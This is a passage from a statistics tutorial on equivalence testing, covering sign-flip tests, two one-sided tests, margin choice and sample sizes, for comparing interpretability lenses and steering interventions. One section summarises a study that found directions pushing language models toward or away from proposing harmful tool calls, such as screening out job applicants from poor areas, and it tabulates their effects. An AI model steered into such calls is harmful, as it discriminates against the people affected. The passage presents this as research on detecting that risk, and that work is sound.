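A significant difference may also come from how the researcher measured the effects. Majhi used sign-flip tests to track how neural networks separate classes of images during training. With the original measure of overlap, which had units of length, 5,633 of 12,375 tests were significant. At the first stage of training, every significant result was in the wrong direction, because the representations were spreading out and the overlap grew with them. Dividing the overlap by the scale left 2,707 significant results and corrected the direction. In a lens comparison, pushes of unequal length could cause the same problem.

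### Testing against the margin instead of zero

A shift turns the sign-flip test into an equivalence test. The researcher takes the equivalence margin $\delta$, which the next section explains how to choose, and tests whether the average difference is above $-\delta$ and below $\delta$. To test the lower limit, add $\delta$ to every family average and count how often random signs give an average at least as high as the shifted one. To test the upper limit, subtract $\delta$ and count how often they give one at least as low:

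$$p_- = \frac{1}{2^F}\,\#\left\{s : \frac{1}{F}\sum_f s_f(\bar d_f + \delta) \ge \bar d + \delta\right\},$$

$$p_+ = \frac{1}{2^F}\,\#\left\{s : \frac{1}{F}\sum_f s_f(\bar d_f - \delta) \le \bar d - \delta\right\}.$$

If both p-values are at most 0.05, the lenses pass. Hemerik describes the same pair of tests with a t-statistic, but here we use sign flips instead. A later section explains how to combine this result with the result of the test for a difference.

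These tests are one-sided, so the mirror image doesn't count and the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^F$, which makes five families enough to pass at the 5% level. With the five averages above and an invented margin of 0.2 nats, adding the margin makes all five positive and subtracting it makes all five negative, so both p-values are 1/32 (0.031) and the lenses pass. With a margin of 0.1 nats, the family at 0.13 lies outside the margin, $p_+$ rises to 2/32 (0.0625), and the lenses fail. Five families pass at the 5% level only if every family average lies inside the margin, so these data would pass with any margin above 0.13 nats.

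This test requires the family differences to be symmetric about the margin when the true average equals the margin. If the true average is beyond the margin, the test only becomes stricter. Adding the same amount to every family difference raises the observed average by that amount and any sign-flipped average by no more, so $p_+$ cannot fall.

Two lenses whose effects differ by $\delta$ on average are not exchangeable, so exchangeability can't justify this symmetry. The researcher has to argue for it from the likely shape of the differences. If lens B's effects are always 10% weaker than lens A's, for example, the differences are a tenth of A's effects and therefore as skewed as A's effects. Hemerik and colleagues extend their large-sample result to one-sided hypotheses of this kind, which supports using the shifted test on skewed differences when there are many families.

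With few families, skewed differences can lead to false claims of equivalence. Suppose the margin is 0.2 nats, and lens A is stronger by 0.1 nats in 90% of families and by 1.1 nats in the rest. The true average difference is 0.2 nats, so the lenses should pass at most 5% of the time. But a sample of ten families has a 35% chance of including none with the large difference, in which case the lenses pass with a p-value of about 0.001. No analysis of those ten families could reveal the problem, because they all have the small difference. With 40 families, the chance of wrongly passing falls to about 8%.

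## Setting the equivalence margin

The five family averages in the previous section passed an equivalence test with a margin δ of 0.2 nats and failed it with a margin of 0.1, so the result depended on the choice of δ. That choice depends on how a difference in nats affects the model's output and on what people will use the lens for, so a statistical test can't determine it.

### What a difference in nats means

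A paired difference of $d$ nats means that the target is $e^d$ times as probable under lens A as under lens B. A difference of 0.1 nats is a factor of 1.105, 0.2 nats is a factor of 1.22, and −0.2 nats is a factor of 0.82, so a margin of 0.2 allows the target to be up to 22% more probable or up to 18% less probable under A. The margin applies to the average of $d$, which corresponds to the geometric mean of these factors, so single items can lie well outside it.

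The same factor has different consequences at different probabilities.

| Target's probability under lens B | Under lens A if $d$ = 0.1 | Under lens A if $d$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.977 |

When the target word has a probability of 0.001, a difference of 0.1 nats in its log-probability adds about one occurrence in 10,000 samples, and a researcher who looks only at the model's most probable word would never notice. At a probability of 0.5, the same difference adds about five occurrences in 100 samples and may change which word is most probable. Rare outputs can still matter if each one is harmful, since the difference at 0.001 adds about 105 occurrences over a million prompts.

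When the target's probability is close to 1, a small difference in nats can correspond to a large relative difference in how often samples miss the target. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.995 adds only 0.1 nats to the log-probability, but it reduces the share of samples without the target from 10% to about 0.5%. It is therefore worth recording the target's probabilities under lens A in a pilot run and calculating how much a difference of δ would change the failure rate at those values.

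### The smallest difference that would change a decision

Suppose a team uses lens A to make a model name a chosen concept, and would keep using the method as long as the concept's probability on a typical item stayed above 60%. In a pilot run, lens A raises that probability to 70%. Lens B could fall short of lens A by $\ln(0.70/0.60) = 0.15$ nats before the team would reject it, so the margin δ is 0.15 nats.

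This calculation only limits how much weaker lens B's effect may be. If a stronger effect would do no harm, this limit is enough, and the test is a non-inferiority test. If a stronger effect would make the text incoherent, the team also needs a limit on how much stronger it may be, and the two limits can differ in size.

The advantage of this method is that a pass means the team can switch lenses. Koobs and Koning (2026) formalize this argument in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. If the loss from every option depends only on whether the true difference is above or below one value, then a decision-maker who guards against the worst plausible case needs to know only the result of a test at that value.

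However, few decisions have such a sharp threshold. A shortfall of 0.16 nats is hardly worse than one of 0.14. People who publish a lens also can't know what its users will need. A classroom demonstration might tolerate a difference of 0.5 nats and a safety check only 0.05. Koobs and Koning argue that if practical decisions often depended on a single value, researchers would not find it so hard to choose a margin. Their argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a team can have a real threshold without knowing how to express it in nats. The team in the example above knew that it needed 60%, but it could not convert this into a margin until it had measured lens A in a pilot run.

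### A fraction of the reference lens's effect

A researcher with no particular decision in mind can set δ as a fraction $f$ of the average effect of lens A, the reference. If $f$ is 0.1 and the reference effect is 3 nats, δ is 0.3 nats, and a pass means lens B has between 90% and 110% of lens A's effect. The strongest argument for this method is that it keeps the margin in proportion to the reference effect. A difference of 0.3 nats is minor when lens A's effect is 3 nats, but is three quarters of an effect of 0.4 nats. The researcher can also use the same fraction for several models or layers whose effects differ in size.

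A margin set as a small fraction of the effect can still allow a large difference when the effect is large. Ten per cent of a 6-nat effect is 0.6 nats, which is a factor of 1.8 in probability.

The fraction also depends on how rare the target was before the intervention. In an earlier example, starting from a rarer target raised the effects of lenses A and B from 3.0 and 2.7 nats to 8.0 and 7.7. The paired difference stayed at 0.3 nats, but lens B's shortfall fell from 10% of lens A's effect to less than 4%. Choosing rarer targets can therefore make a substitute lens pass even when the difference between the two lenses' effects hasn't changed. A claim that lens B "retains 90% of the effect" should come with the range of the targets' probabilities before the intervention.

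The reference effect is also an estimate, and its uncertainty has to enter the test. If the researcher computes δ from the observed effect and then treats it as a known constant, an overestimate of lens A's effect widens the margin and nothing in the analysis allows for the error. The remedy is to move the margin into the quantity under test. When lens A's true effect is positive, requiring the average difference to lie within a fraction $f$ of it is the same as requiring

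$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-f)\,e^A - e^B\right] < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[(1+f)\,e^A - e^B\right] > 0.$$

The researcher computes both expressions for every item and resamples their averages by family, as for $d$. Neither condition contains a separate margin, so the researcher doesn't have to treat an estimate as a constant.

Suppose lens A's average effect is 2.0 nats with a standard error of 0.30, the average difference between the lenses is 0.13 nats with a standard error of 0.04, and $f$ is 0.1. With a constant margin of 0.20 nats, the lenses narrowly pass, because the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference is 0.196. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the difference minus $f$ times lens A's effect has an average of −0.07 and a standard error of 0.05. The upper end of its 90% interval is 0.012, which is above zero, so the lenses fail.

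Allowing for the uncertainty can also help a substitute lens pass. If lens B is weaker by roughly the same percentage everywhere, families with larger effects will also have larger differences, and the two errors will partly cancel. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.024 and the lenses pass comfortably. Resampling both lenses' effects together accounts for the correlation automatically.

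In *Making two action heads agree*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to robots. Their controllers plan each movement twice, once as joint angles and once as positions of the robot's hand, and the two plans may pass an obstacle on different sides. The raw effect, Δ, is the mismatch rate expected if the two plans chose sides independently, minus the observed rate. They divide Δ by a ceiling, C, which is high when both plans vary in the side they take and low when either nearly always takes the same side. They recompute both Δ and C in every bootstrap resample.

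Without this division, a controller that had lost its variety would pass the equivalence test too easily, because Δ can never exceed C. In one group of runs, Δ was only 0.022, but C was also 0.022, so the normalised effect was 100%. When C is close to zero, Sun and colleagues regard the test as uninformative, because a ratio of two tiny numbers can take almost any value. If C is exactly zero, they leave the ratio undefined instead of reporting 0% or 100%.

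C is a ceiling, not the effect of a reference lens, but the arithmetic is the same when lens A barely works. If lens A's effect is 0.05 nats with a standard error of 0.05, a margin of 10% of that effect is 0.005 nats, and the true effect may be zero. Lens B would be very unlikely to pass such a test, and we would learn nothing about it from the failure. Sun and colleagues also divide one average by the other instead of averaging the ratios from each condition. Averaging ratios in a lens comparison could let a single item on which lens A has an effect of 0.01 nats dominate the result.

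### The variation between refits of one lens

The margin can also come from $\tau_A$, the standard deviation of lens A's average effect from one fit to another. If this variation is roughly normal, two independent fits will differ by less than

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\tau_A \approx 2.8\,\tau_A$$

about 95% of the time. Using this value as δ gives 0.083 nats when $\tau_A$ is 0.03.

The margin can be set at the difference between two fits of lens A. Anyone who would accept either fit has little reason to reject a substitute that differs from lens A by no more than that amount. This method also does not require judging how people will use the lens.

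Its main weakness is that a less reliable reference gives a wider margin. If lens A was fitted on very little text and $\tau_A$ is 0.20 nats, δ becomes 0.55 nats, and lens B can pass even if the target is 1.7 times as probable under one lens as under the other. A researcher could therefore make the test easier by using a worse version of lens A. The estimate of $\tau_A$ is also imprecise when it comes from only a few fits. With five, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

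Refitting errors also tend to cancel when several laboratories each fit their own lens A and pool their results, but a substitute that is always 0.08 nats weaker will still be 0.08 nats weaker in the pooled result.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used noise to set an equivalence margin in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, a study of a robot arm whose controller sometimes stalls. When it stalls, a small trained network can briefly take over and move the arm, or a simple script can return the arm to an earlier position. On the one task where the network clearly helped, it raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points. The researchers would call the two remedies equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lay within ±5 points. They based that margin on an early estimate of how much success rates varied between repeated rounds.

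A margin of five points is 37% of the network's effect, so the script's effect could be more than a third smaller and still pass. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that by "equivalent" they mean not distinguishable at the benchmark's resolution. The script did not consistently meet the criterion, although its estimated success rate was within a point of the network's. For a lens with an effect of 3 nats, a 37% margin would be 1.1 nats, or a factor of three in probability.

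After setting the margin, the researchers ran identical code eleven times on the same test cases, and the uncorrected controller's success rate varied over a range of 14.5 points. A margin that wide would have been larger than the whole effect, so even a remedy that did nothing would have fallen within it.

Noise is more useful as a lower limit on δ than as the value itself. Sun and colleagues set their margin at 2%, between the noise and the weakest effect they treated as real. Control runs that should have had no effect gave normalised effects of at most 1.44% after an allowance for sampling error, and the weakest mechanism they treated as real gave 5.93%. For lenses, the lower limit can come from the variation between refits, and the upper limit from a decision or a fraction of the reference effect. If the lower limit is above the upper one, lens A is not reproducible enough for the purpose,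 and the first task is to fit it on more text.

### What a wide margin can hide

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, use a threshold nearly as large as the effect of interest. They examine why language models make more mistakes on puzzles that need many exact steps. They argue that if the cause were a preference for a certain style of reasoning and not a limit of the architecture, fine-tuning on examples of the ideal length should recover at least 5 percentage points of accuracy. They chose this figure because it was close to the gain in another of their conditions, which averaged 5.7 points over twelve models. Fine-tuning recovered 0.9 points.

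The threshold is reasonable for separating two explanations that predict gains of different sizes, but it would be a poor equivalence margin. A true gain of 4 points would count as negligible even though it is 70% of the effect under discussion. Likewise, if δ equaled lens A's whole effect, a lens B with no effect would be on the boundary of equivalence.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make models more or less likely to propose harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor areas. Their experiment is close to a lens comparison, because it tests whether a direction obtained from a compressed model can replace one obtained from the original. They estimated a "native" direction using labels from the original model's responses and a "shadow" direction using labels from a 4-bit copy's responses, and applied both to the original.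 A reviewer suggested a margin of ±7 percentage points for the difference between the two effects. All five comparisons fell inside it, but the margin is larger than some of the effects.

The table compares the margin with the native direction's effect. The last column gives the intervals from the paper's main analysis, which are wider than those used with the margin.

| Model and aim of the push | Native effect (points) | 7 points as a share of it | Interval for native minus shadow |
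|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, more harmful calls | +76.5 | 9% | −4.6 to 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, more | +19.7 | 36% | −2.5 to 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fewer | −26.5 | 26% | −7.0 to 3.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, more | +6.3 | 112% | −4.6 to 0.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B, fewer | −6.0 | 116% | −1.4 to 1.7 |

For Qwen, passing the equivalence test at ±7 points is good evidence that the shadow direction works about as well as the native one. For Ministral, it is almost no evidence, because a direction with no effect at all would also differ from the native one by less than 7 points. Both Ministral comparisons pass, but their intervals show that the evidence for equivalence is stronger in one than in the other. The intervals include differences of up to about 28% of the native effect when the aim was to reduce harmful calls, and up to 73% when the aim was to increase them.

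Bonás and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory. They introduced the margin after inspecting the results and note that no one had independently established that 7 points was negligible in practice. Their caution is appropriate, because a researcher who already knows the intervals can always find a margin that contains them.

### Fixed margins or data-dependent bounds

Koobs and Koning would drop the fixed margin for most purposes. They propose choosing only the error rate α in advance and then reporting the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would have passed. If μ is the true average difference, this bound satisfies

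$$\Pr\left(|\mu| < \hat\Delta_\alpha\right) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The bound on the size of the average difference is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. If the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.13 nats, the bound is 0.13 nats. Its confidence level is 95%, not 90%, because the true difference can lie beyond only one end of the interval at a time, and each end has an error rate of 5%.

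Reporting a bound lets readers with different needs use the same result. Suppose that one reader can tolerate a difference of 0.1 nats and another 0.3. A pass at a fixed margin of 0.2 is enough for the second reader but doesn't tell the first whether the difference is small enough. A bound of 0.08 nats is enough for both. Koobs and Koning show that, for any decision whose loss rises with the size of the true difference, the loss will, with probability at least 1 − α, be no greater than if the difference were equal to the bound. The loss can exceed that amount only if the true difference is at least as large as the bound, which happens with probability at most α.

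Westlake proposed something similar to the data-dependent bound for drug trials in 1976, but regulators settled on margins fixed in advance, and draft European rules from 2025 still require them. Critics object that a data-dependent bound can't confirm equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson point out that the bound is constructed so that the data always reject a difference that large, so the rejection is not a real test. Ng adds that an identical second experiment would reject the same value only half the time, because either experiment is equally likely to give the larger bound. Koobs and Koning reply that these objections treat the bound as a test, when it should be judged by how much its guarantee helps someone make a decision.

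Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report the same kind of number but claim less for it. They studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over scoring research proposals. For each result that showed no clear effect, they report the smallest margin that the 90% interval fits inside, which they call an "exclusion bound". The bound rules out effects of that size or larger, but they do not declare equivalence, because they took the bound from the data instead of choosing it beforehand as the smallest effect of interest.

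When Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same background facts, the gap between the versions' scores changed by 0.06 standard deviations, with a bound of 0.143. The gap was about 0.3, so the facts could still account for nearly half of it. In a replication on another model family, the bound for a different intervention was 0.427, and Zhang and Yang describe that result as inconclusive. Both bounds are equally valid statistically, but neither establishes that the remaining difference is small enough to ignore. This is consistent with Koobs and Koning's guarantee, which concerns how large the difference is and not whether it matters.

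The guarantee also requires the researcher to choose the error rate α before seeing the data. It no longer holds if the researcher computes bounds for 90%, 95% and 99% confidence and reports the most attractive one. Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. An e-value is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most one, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher computes an e-value for every possible margin and takes the smallest margin whose e-value is at least 1/α. This gives a bound for each error rate, and the researcher may choose among them after seeing them all, but each bound is usually wider than one designed for that error rate alone.

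These curves are also easy to combine. A researcher can multiply the e-values at each margin if they come from two independent experiments. If they come from two analyses of the same data, such as one that groups items by target word and one that groups them by template, the researcher can take a weighted average at each margin instead, which is valid however closely the analyses are related.

| What the researcher reports | What must be fixed in advance | Guarantee |
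|---|---|---|
| A pass at a fixed margin | δ and α | If the true difference is δ or more, the chance of passing is at most α |
| A data-dependent bound | α | The bound exceeds the true difference with probability at least 1 − α |
| A curve of bounds from e-values | The method of computing the e-values | The error rate divided by the chosen α averages at most one, even if the choice depends on the data |
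| A pass at a margin chosen to fit the results | Nothing | None for the claim of equivalence |

A fixed margin is still useful for deciding whether to replace one lens with another, because the decision is yes or no, and fixing δ early prevents the researcher from moving the threshold to suit the result. But readers with other needs may want more than the verdict. Sun and colleagues report both the verdict at their 2% margin and the distance from zero to the farther end of the interval, and researchers comparing lenses can do the same without extra experiments. If the margin was 0.15 nats and that distance is 0.13, the lenses pass, but a reader who needs agreement within 0.1 nats can see that the experiment did not establish it.

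## Two one-sided tests and the possible verdicts

An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that two lenses differ by at least the margin δ. They could differ in either direction, so the researcher splits this hypothesis in two. If μ is the true average difference, the null hypotheses are

$$H_-:\ \mu \le -\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_+:\ \mu \ge \delta.$$

The null hypothesis $H_-$ is that lens A's effect is weaker than lens B's by at least δ, and $H_+$ is that it is stronger by at least δ. The lenses count as equivalent only if the researcher can reject both hypotheses. This procedure, known as two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from drug research. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) applied it to test whether two formulations deliver the same amount of a drug to the bloodstream.

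With $\bar d$ as the mean of the $F$ family averages and $s_F$ as their standard deviation, the test statistics are

$$T_- = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{s_F/\sqrt F}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\bar d - \delta}{s_F/\sqrt F}.$$

$T_-$ and $T_+$ are the signed distances, in standard errors, of the observed mean from the lower and upper limits, and are positive when the mean is above the limit. The researcher rejects $H_-$ if $T_- > t$ and $H_+$ if $T_+ < -t$, where $t$ is the 95th percentile of Student's distribution with $F-1$ degrees of freedom.

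The five invented family averages used earlier have a mean of 0.05 nats and a standard error of 0.024. With a margin of 0.1 nats, $T_-$ is 6.2 and $T_+$ is −2.1, which give p-values of 0.002 and 0.054. The data rule out that lens A is weaker by 0.1 nats or more, but they don't quite rule out that it is stronger by that much, so the lenses fail the equivalence test. Rejecting $H_-$ alone wouldn't show equivalence, because we would also reject it if lens A were stronger by 3 nats. Both p-values must be at most 0.05, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger one, 0.054.

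### Why each test can use 5%

TOST doesn't need a stricter threshold, although running two tests usually calls for one because each is another chance of a false positive. A claim of equivalence is false only if the true difference is outside the margin, in which case either $H_-$ or $H_+$ is true. If $H_+$ is true, the lenses can pass only if the test wrongly rejects it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to reject $H_-$ as well can't raise that chance. The same argument applies if $H_-$ is true. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, treat this as a case of the intersection-union test, a general method in which a claim requires rejecting every hypothesis on a list.

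The chance of wrongly passing can be far below 5%. If the observed standard error is more than about 0.6δ, no mean is far enough from both limits to pass, so even identical lenses fail.

Schuirmann compared TOST with the older practice of testing for a difference and accepting equivalence if the result was not significant and the experiment had an estimated power of 80%. The older rule allows many more false claims of equivalence. If the true difference equals δ and the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it, one experiment in five will miss it and wrongly support equivalence. Like any rule that requires a non-significant test for a difference, it also makes equivalence harder to establish with a more precise experiment.

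### The 90% interval rule

Rearranging the two conditions for passing gives

$$T_- > t \iff \bar d - t\,\frac{s_F}{\sqrt F} > -\delta, \qquad T_+ < -t \iff \bar d + t\,\frac{s_F}{\sqrt F} < \delta.$$

The left-hand sides of the rearranged inequalities are the two ends of the 90% $t$ interval, so the lenses pass exactly when the whole interval lies inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.102 nats, so the lenses pass with a margin of 0.2 nats but not with a margin of 0.1 nats.

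The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has its own 5% error rate. Berger and Hsu warn that the interval matches the two tests only if the error rate is the same at both ends. A 90% interval that missed the true value 1% of the time on one side and 9% on the other would let unsuitable lenses pass up to 9% of the time.

In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) recommend reporting the interval next to the margin. The interval also shows the direction of any remaining difference.

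In the bootstrap version, the researcher checks whether the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resampled averages both lie inside the margin. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a rule of this kind in *Beyond Success Rate*, a study of whether robots use the facts stored in their memory. They replaced stored records with ones containing either the same fact or a different one, and compared how often each replacement changed the outcome. They called the two rates equivalent only if a 90% bootstrap interval for the difference lay within ±7.5 percentage points.

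The bootstrap version is approximate, because percentile intervals from few families are too narrow. With five families, lenses that differ by exactly δ could pass about 11% of the time instead of 5%. With twenty families, the figure is about 6.5%.

Knopov and Shvai simulated a related problem, comparing two training methods by training several models with each. They resampled both the training runs and the test items. When most of the variation came from the runs, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94 to 95% with five to eight. When the runs' scores on the same items were more highly correlated, coverage was only 90% with five runs. Resampling only the items gave about 53% coverage regardless of the number of runs. Judging a lens-fitting method from a single fit has the same weakness, because it ignores the variation between fits.

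Knopov and Shvai use the $t$ interval to make the decision and the bootstrap to describe uncertainty. This approach is also sensible for lenses when there are fewer than about twenty families.

### Four verdicts

TOST checks whether the difference between the two lenses' effects is small enough to treat them as equivalent, and the sign-flip test checks whether the difference is distinguishable from zero. Together they give four possible verdicts.

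| Sign-flip test | TOST | Verdict | What the researcher may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Pass | Equivalent | The average difference is smaller than δ, and its direction is unclear |
| Significant | Pass | Detectably different but negligible | The average difference is real but smaller than δ |
| Significant | Fail | Different | The average difference is real, and may be δ or more |
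| Not significant | Fail | Inconclusive | Neither a difference nor equivalence |

Either of the first two verdicts establishes functional equivalence, but none of the four supports the claim that the lenses have identical effects.

Using both tests doesn't require a correction either. The claim that the difference is smaller than δ is false only if the true difference is at least δ, and the claim that there is a difference is false only if the true difference is zero. At most one of these claims can be false, so the chance of making a false claim is never more than 5%.

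Knopov and Shvai's comparisons of training methods include an example of each verdict. They paired runs that shared a random seed and measured accuracy, with a margin of one percentage point. They compared versions of BERT, an older language model, on the language-understanding tasks MNLI, SST-2 and RTE. The verdicts in the table depend on whether the 90% interval includes zero, rather than on a sign-flip test.

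| Comparison | Pairs | Mean difference (points) | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, image classifier | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Equivalent |
| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Detectably different but negligible |
| Two learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Different |
| Two learning rates, RTE | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | Different |
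| One or two million training steps, RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | Inconclusive |

Two comparisons, on RTE and SST-2, received the verdict "different". On RTE the whole interval lies beyond the margin, so the difference is too large to ignore. On SST-2 the interval extends past the margin by only a hundredth of a point, and a few more runs might have changed the verdict to "negligible". Researchers who report that two lenses are different should therefore say whether the whole interval lies outside the margin.

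*When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robot controllers that normally compute each movement in several steps work as well with one. It uses a stricter definition, declaring a relevant difference only if the 90% interval lies completely outside its margin of 3 percentage points. One controller's interval was 0.4 to 4.6 points, which is inconclusive by this definition even though it excludes zero. The definition suits a reader who cares only about large differences, but it doesn't distinguish an experiment too small to detect a difference from one that detected a difference of uncertain size.

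With only five families, the sign-flip test can't reach significance, so the only possible verdicts are "equivalent" and "inconclusive".

### A failed claim of equivalence

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, ran both a sign-flip test and TOST on the same comparison. They gave language models 40 software problems to fix, either directly or after a separate planning stage in which the model could read the problem description. Both versions had a limit of 12,000 tokens. They averaged the results within each problem, so problems took the place of families, and set a margin of ±10 percentage points.

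One outcome was missing. If it counted as a failure, planning lowered the success rate by 10.0 points, with a p-value of 0.099 from the sign-flip test and 0.50 from TOST. The TOST p-value is one half because the estimate lies exactly on the lower equivalence limit, which makes $T_-$ zero. If the missing outcome counted as a success, the estimate was −9.6 points and the p-values were 0.114 and 0.47. The verdict is inconclusive either way. The 95% interval included a loss of 20 points, so the sign-flip result does not show that planning made no difference.

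The experiment also had little chance of passing. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the 90% interval extended about 9.6 points either side of the estimate. To pass, the estimate had to be within about half a point of zero, which would happen in only about one experiment in ten even if planning made no difference.

In another of the study's comparisons, two reasonable methods disagreed about a borderline result. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, planning without access to the description lowered the success rate by 8.3 points. The sign-flip p-value was 0.056, which is not significant, but the 95% bootstrap interval, −15.8 to −0.8, excluded zero. A researcher comparing lenses should decide in advance which test determines the verdict.

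### How many families the test needs

The chance of passing depends on the standard deviation σ of the family averages, the number of families $F$, and the true difference. Suppose that the true difference is zero and that there are enough families to use normal percentiles. The lenses pass if $\bar d$ is closer to zero than $\delta - 1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt F$, which happens with probability

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt F}{\sigma} - 1.645\right) - 1,$$

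where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this to be 80%, Φ has to be 0.9, because a chance difference could push the mean past either limit and each can account for 10% of the failures. The expression in brackets is then 1.282, so

$$F \ge \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{8.56\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Knopov and Shvai give this formula with twice the variance, because they plan for two separate sets of runs instead of paired differences. If σ is 0.3 nats and δ is 0.2 nats, the formula gives 20 families. Using percentiles of the $t$ distribution instead of the normal, as Knopov and Shvai do for small samples, raises this to 21. Halving the margin quadruples the number of families needed.

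Planning for a true difference of zero is optimistic. If the true difference is well away from zero, only the nearer limit matters, and the requirement becomes

$$F \ge \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\delta - |\mu|)^2} \approx \frac{6.18\,\sigma^2}{(\delta - |\mu|)^2}.$$

With the same σ and δ, a true difference of 0.1 nats requires 56 families, and one of 0.15 nats requires 223. A substitute lens that is slightly weaker than the original may therefore be acceptable but need many families to confirm it.

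The two multipliers are easy to confuse. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) assumes a true difference of zero but uses 0.842, the value for a single limit, so its sample sizes give a power of about 60%, not the stated 80%. In one example, Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 test items to show that two compressed versions of a model are equivalent within 2 percentage points. The correct multiplier gives about 3,780. The experiment used 1,000 items, so the correction strengthens Singh's argument that evaluations are often too small to support claims of equivalence. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

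The formula can also show whether an existing experiment was large enough. By this formula, Zhang and colleagues' comparison needed about 110 software problems instead of 40. Knopov and Shvai made the same calculation for an earlier study by Knopov, which had tried to establish equivalence with two runs per method, and found that its chance of success had been about 3%. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method if the methods were truly equal, and about 42 if they differed by as much as the study had observed.

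The researcher has to estimate σ from a pilot, and a small pilot will often underestimate it. Knopov and Shvai tested the whole process on 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, used it to calculate the sample size, and ran the test on new runs. The calculation aimed for an 80% pass rate, but the test passed only 60 to 66% of the time. Replacing the variance estimate with its upper 80% confidence limit raised the pass rate to 78 to 80% and required about 50% more runs. For a pilot with ten families of prompts, the same adjustment multiplies the variance by 1.67, which raises a required sample of 20 families to 33.

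### Rare failures and pooled results

Like the shifted sign-flip test, TOST can wrongly pass a substitute lens that works for most words but fails completely for a few. Knopov and Shvai similarly warn that if a small share of training runs collapse, an experiment with five runs per method will often include no collapsed runs, and the methods can pass much more than 5% of the time even when the true difference is beyond the margin.

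If a substitute lens breaks on 5% of words, an experiment with 20 families has a 36% chance of including none of those words. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 60 families. A researcher who suspects such failures can search for them separately, for example by checking the lens directions of many words for unusual lengths, and should report how common they are.

A pass for a pooled average also doesn't show that the methods are equivalent on each part of the pool. In Knopov's earlier study, the average difference over five test sets was 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. But the differences on two of the sets were 0.028 and −0.012, both outside the margin and in opposite directions. More runs might have produced a pass for the average, but they would not have made the methods equivalent on each set.

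Sujit and colleagues found larger discrepancies in 400 physical trials of each version of a robot controller. The version that computed movements in one step succeeded in 78.5% of trials, compared with 79.0% for the version that used several steps. On individual tasks, however, the single-step version was 13 points worse at closing an oven and 10 points better at opening one, so the pooled result would mislead someone who wanted a robot to close ovens. Similarly, if a researcher averages lens effects over several layers or types of prompt, the claim of equivalence applies to that average. Anyone who intends to use the lens at a single layer needs a test for that layer.

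### Several layers, strengths or models

Whether multiple tests need a correction depends on the claim. A researcher who tests a substitute at ten layers and calls it equivalent only if it passes at all of them needs no correction, for the same reason that the two tests in TOST need none. If the lenses differ by δ or more at even one layer, the substitute has at most a 5% chance of passing at that layer, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing at all ten.

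This requirement makes it harder for a good substitute to pass. If a substitute has an 80% chance of passing at each layer and the results are independent, its chance of passing at all ten is only 11%. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take 35 families in the earlier example instead of 20. The number needed is probably lower than 35, because the researcher runs the same prompts at every layer and the results will be correlated.

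If the researcher instead plans to claim equivalence at whichever layers pass, the tests need a correction. If the lenses differed by exactly δ at all ten layers, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 40% with independent tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each layer then has to pass at 0.5%, so a 99% interval has to fit inside the margin, which takes 34 families in the example. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

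A count of passes can be informative even without a correction for multiple tests. Sujit and colleagues applied TOST to 36 combinations of controller and simulated benchmark, and 23 passed. If every combination had a true gap of at least 3 points, only about two would pass by chance on average, so most of the 23 passes are probably correct. But the count doesn't show which passes are correct, and a borderline pass from such a list is weaker evidence about a single controller than a borderline pass from a test planned in advance.

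The lenses may look most alike at intervention strengths where both do almost nothing or where both push the target's probability close to one, so reporting only the strength that passes would favor those cases. The researcher can choose one strength from a pilot or require a pass at every strength in a stated range. Testing a single comparison against several margins needs no correction for multiple testing, as Knopov and Shvai point out, because any result that passes at a narrow margin also passes at every wider one.

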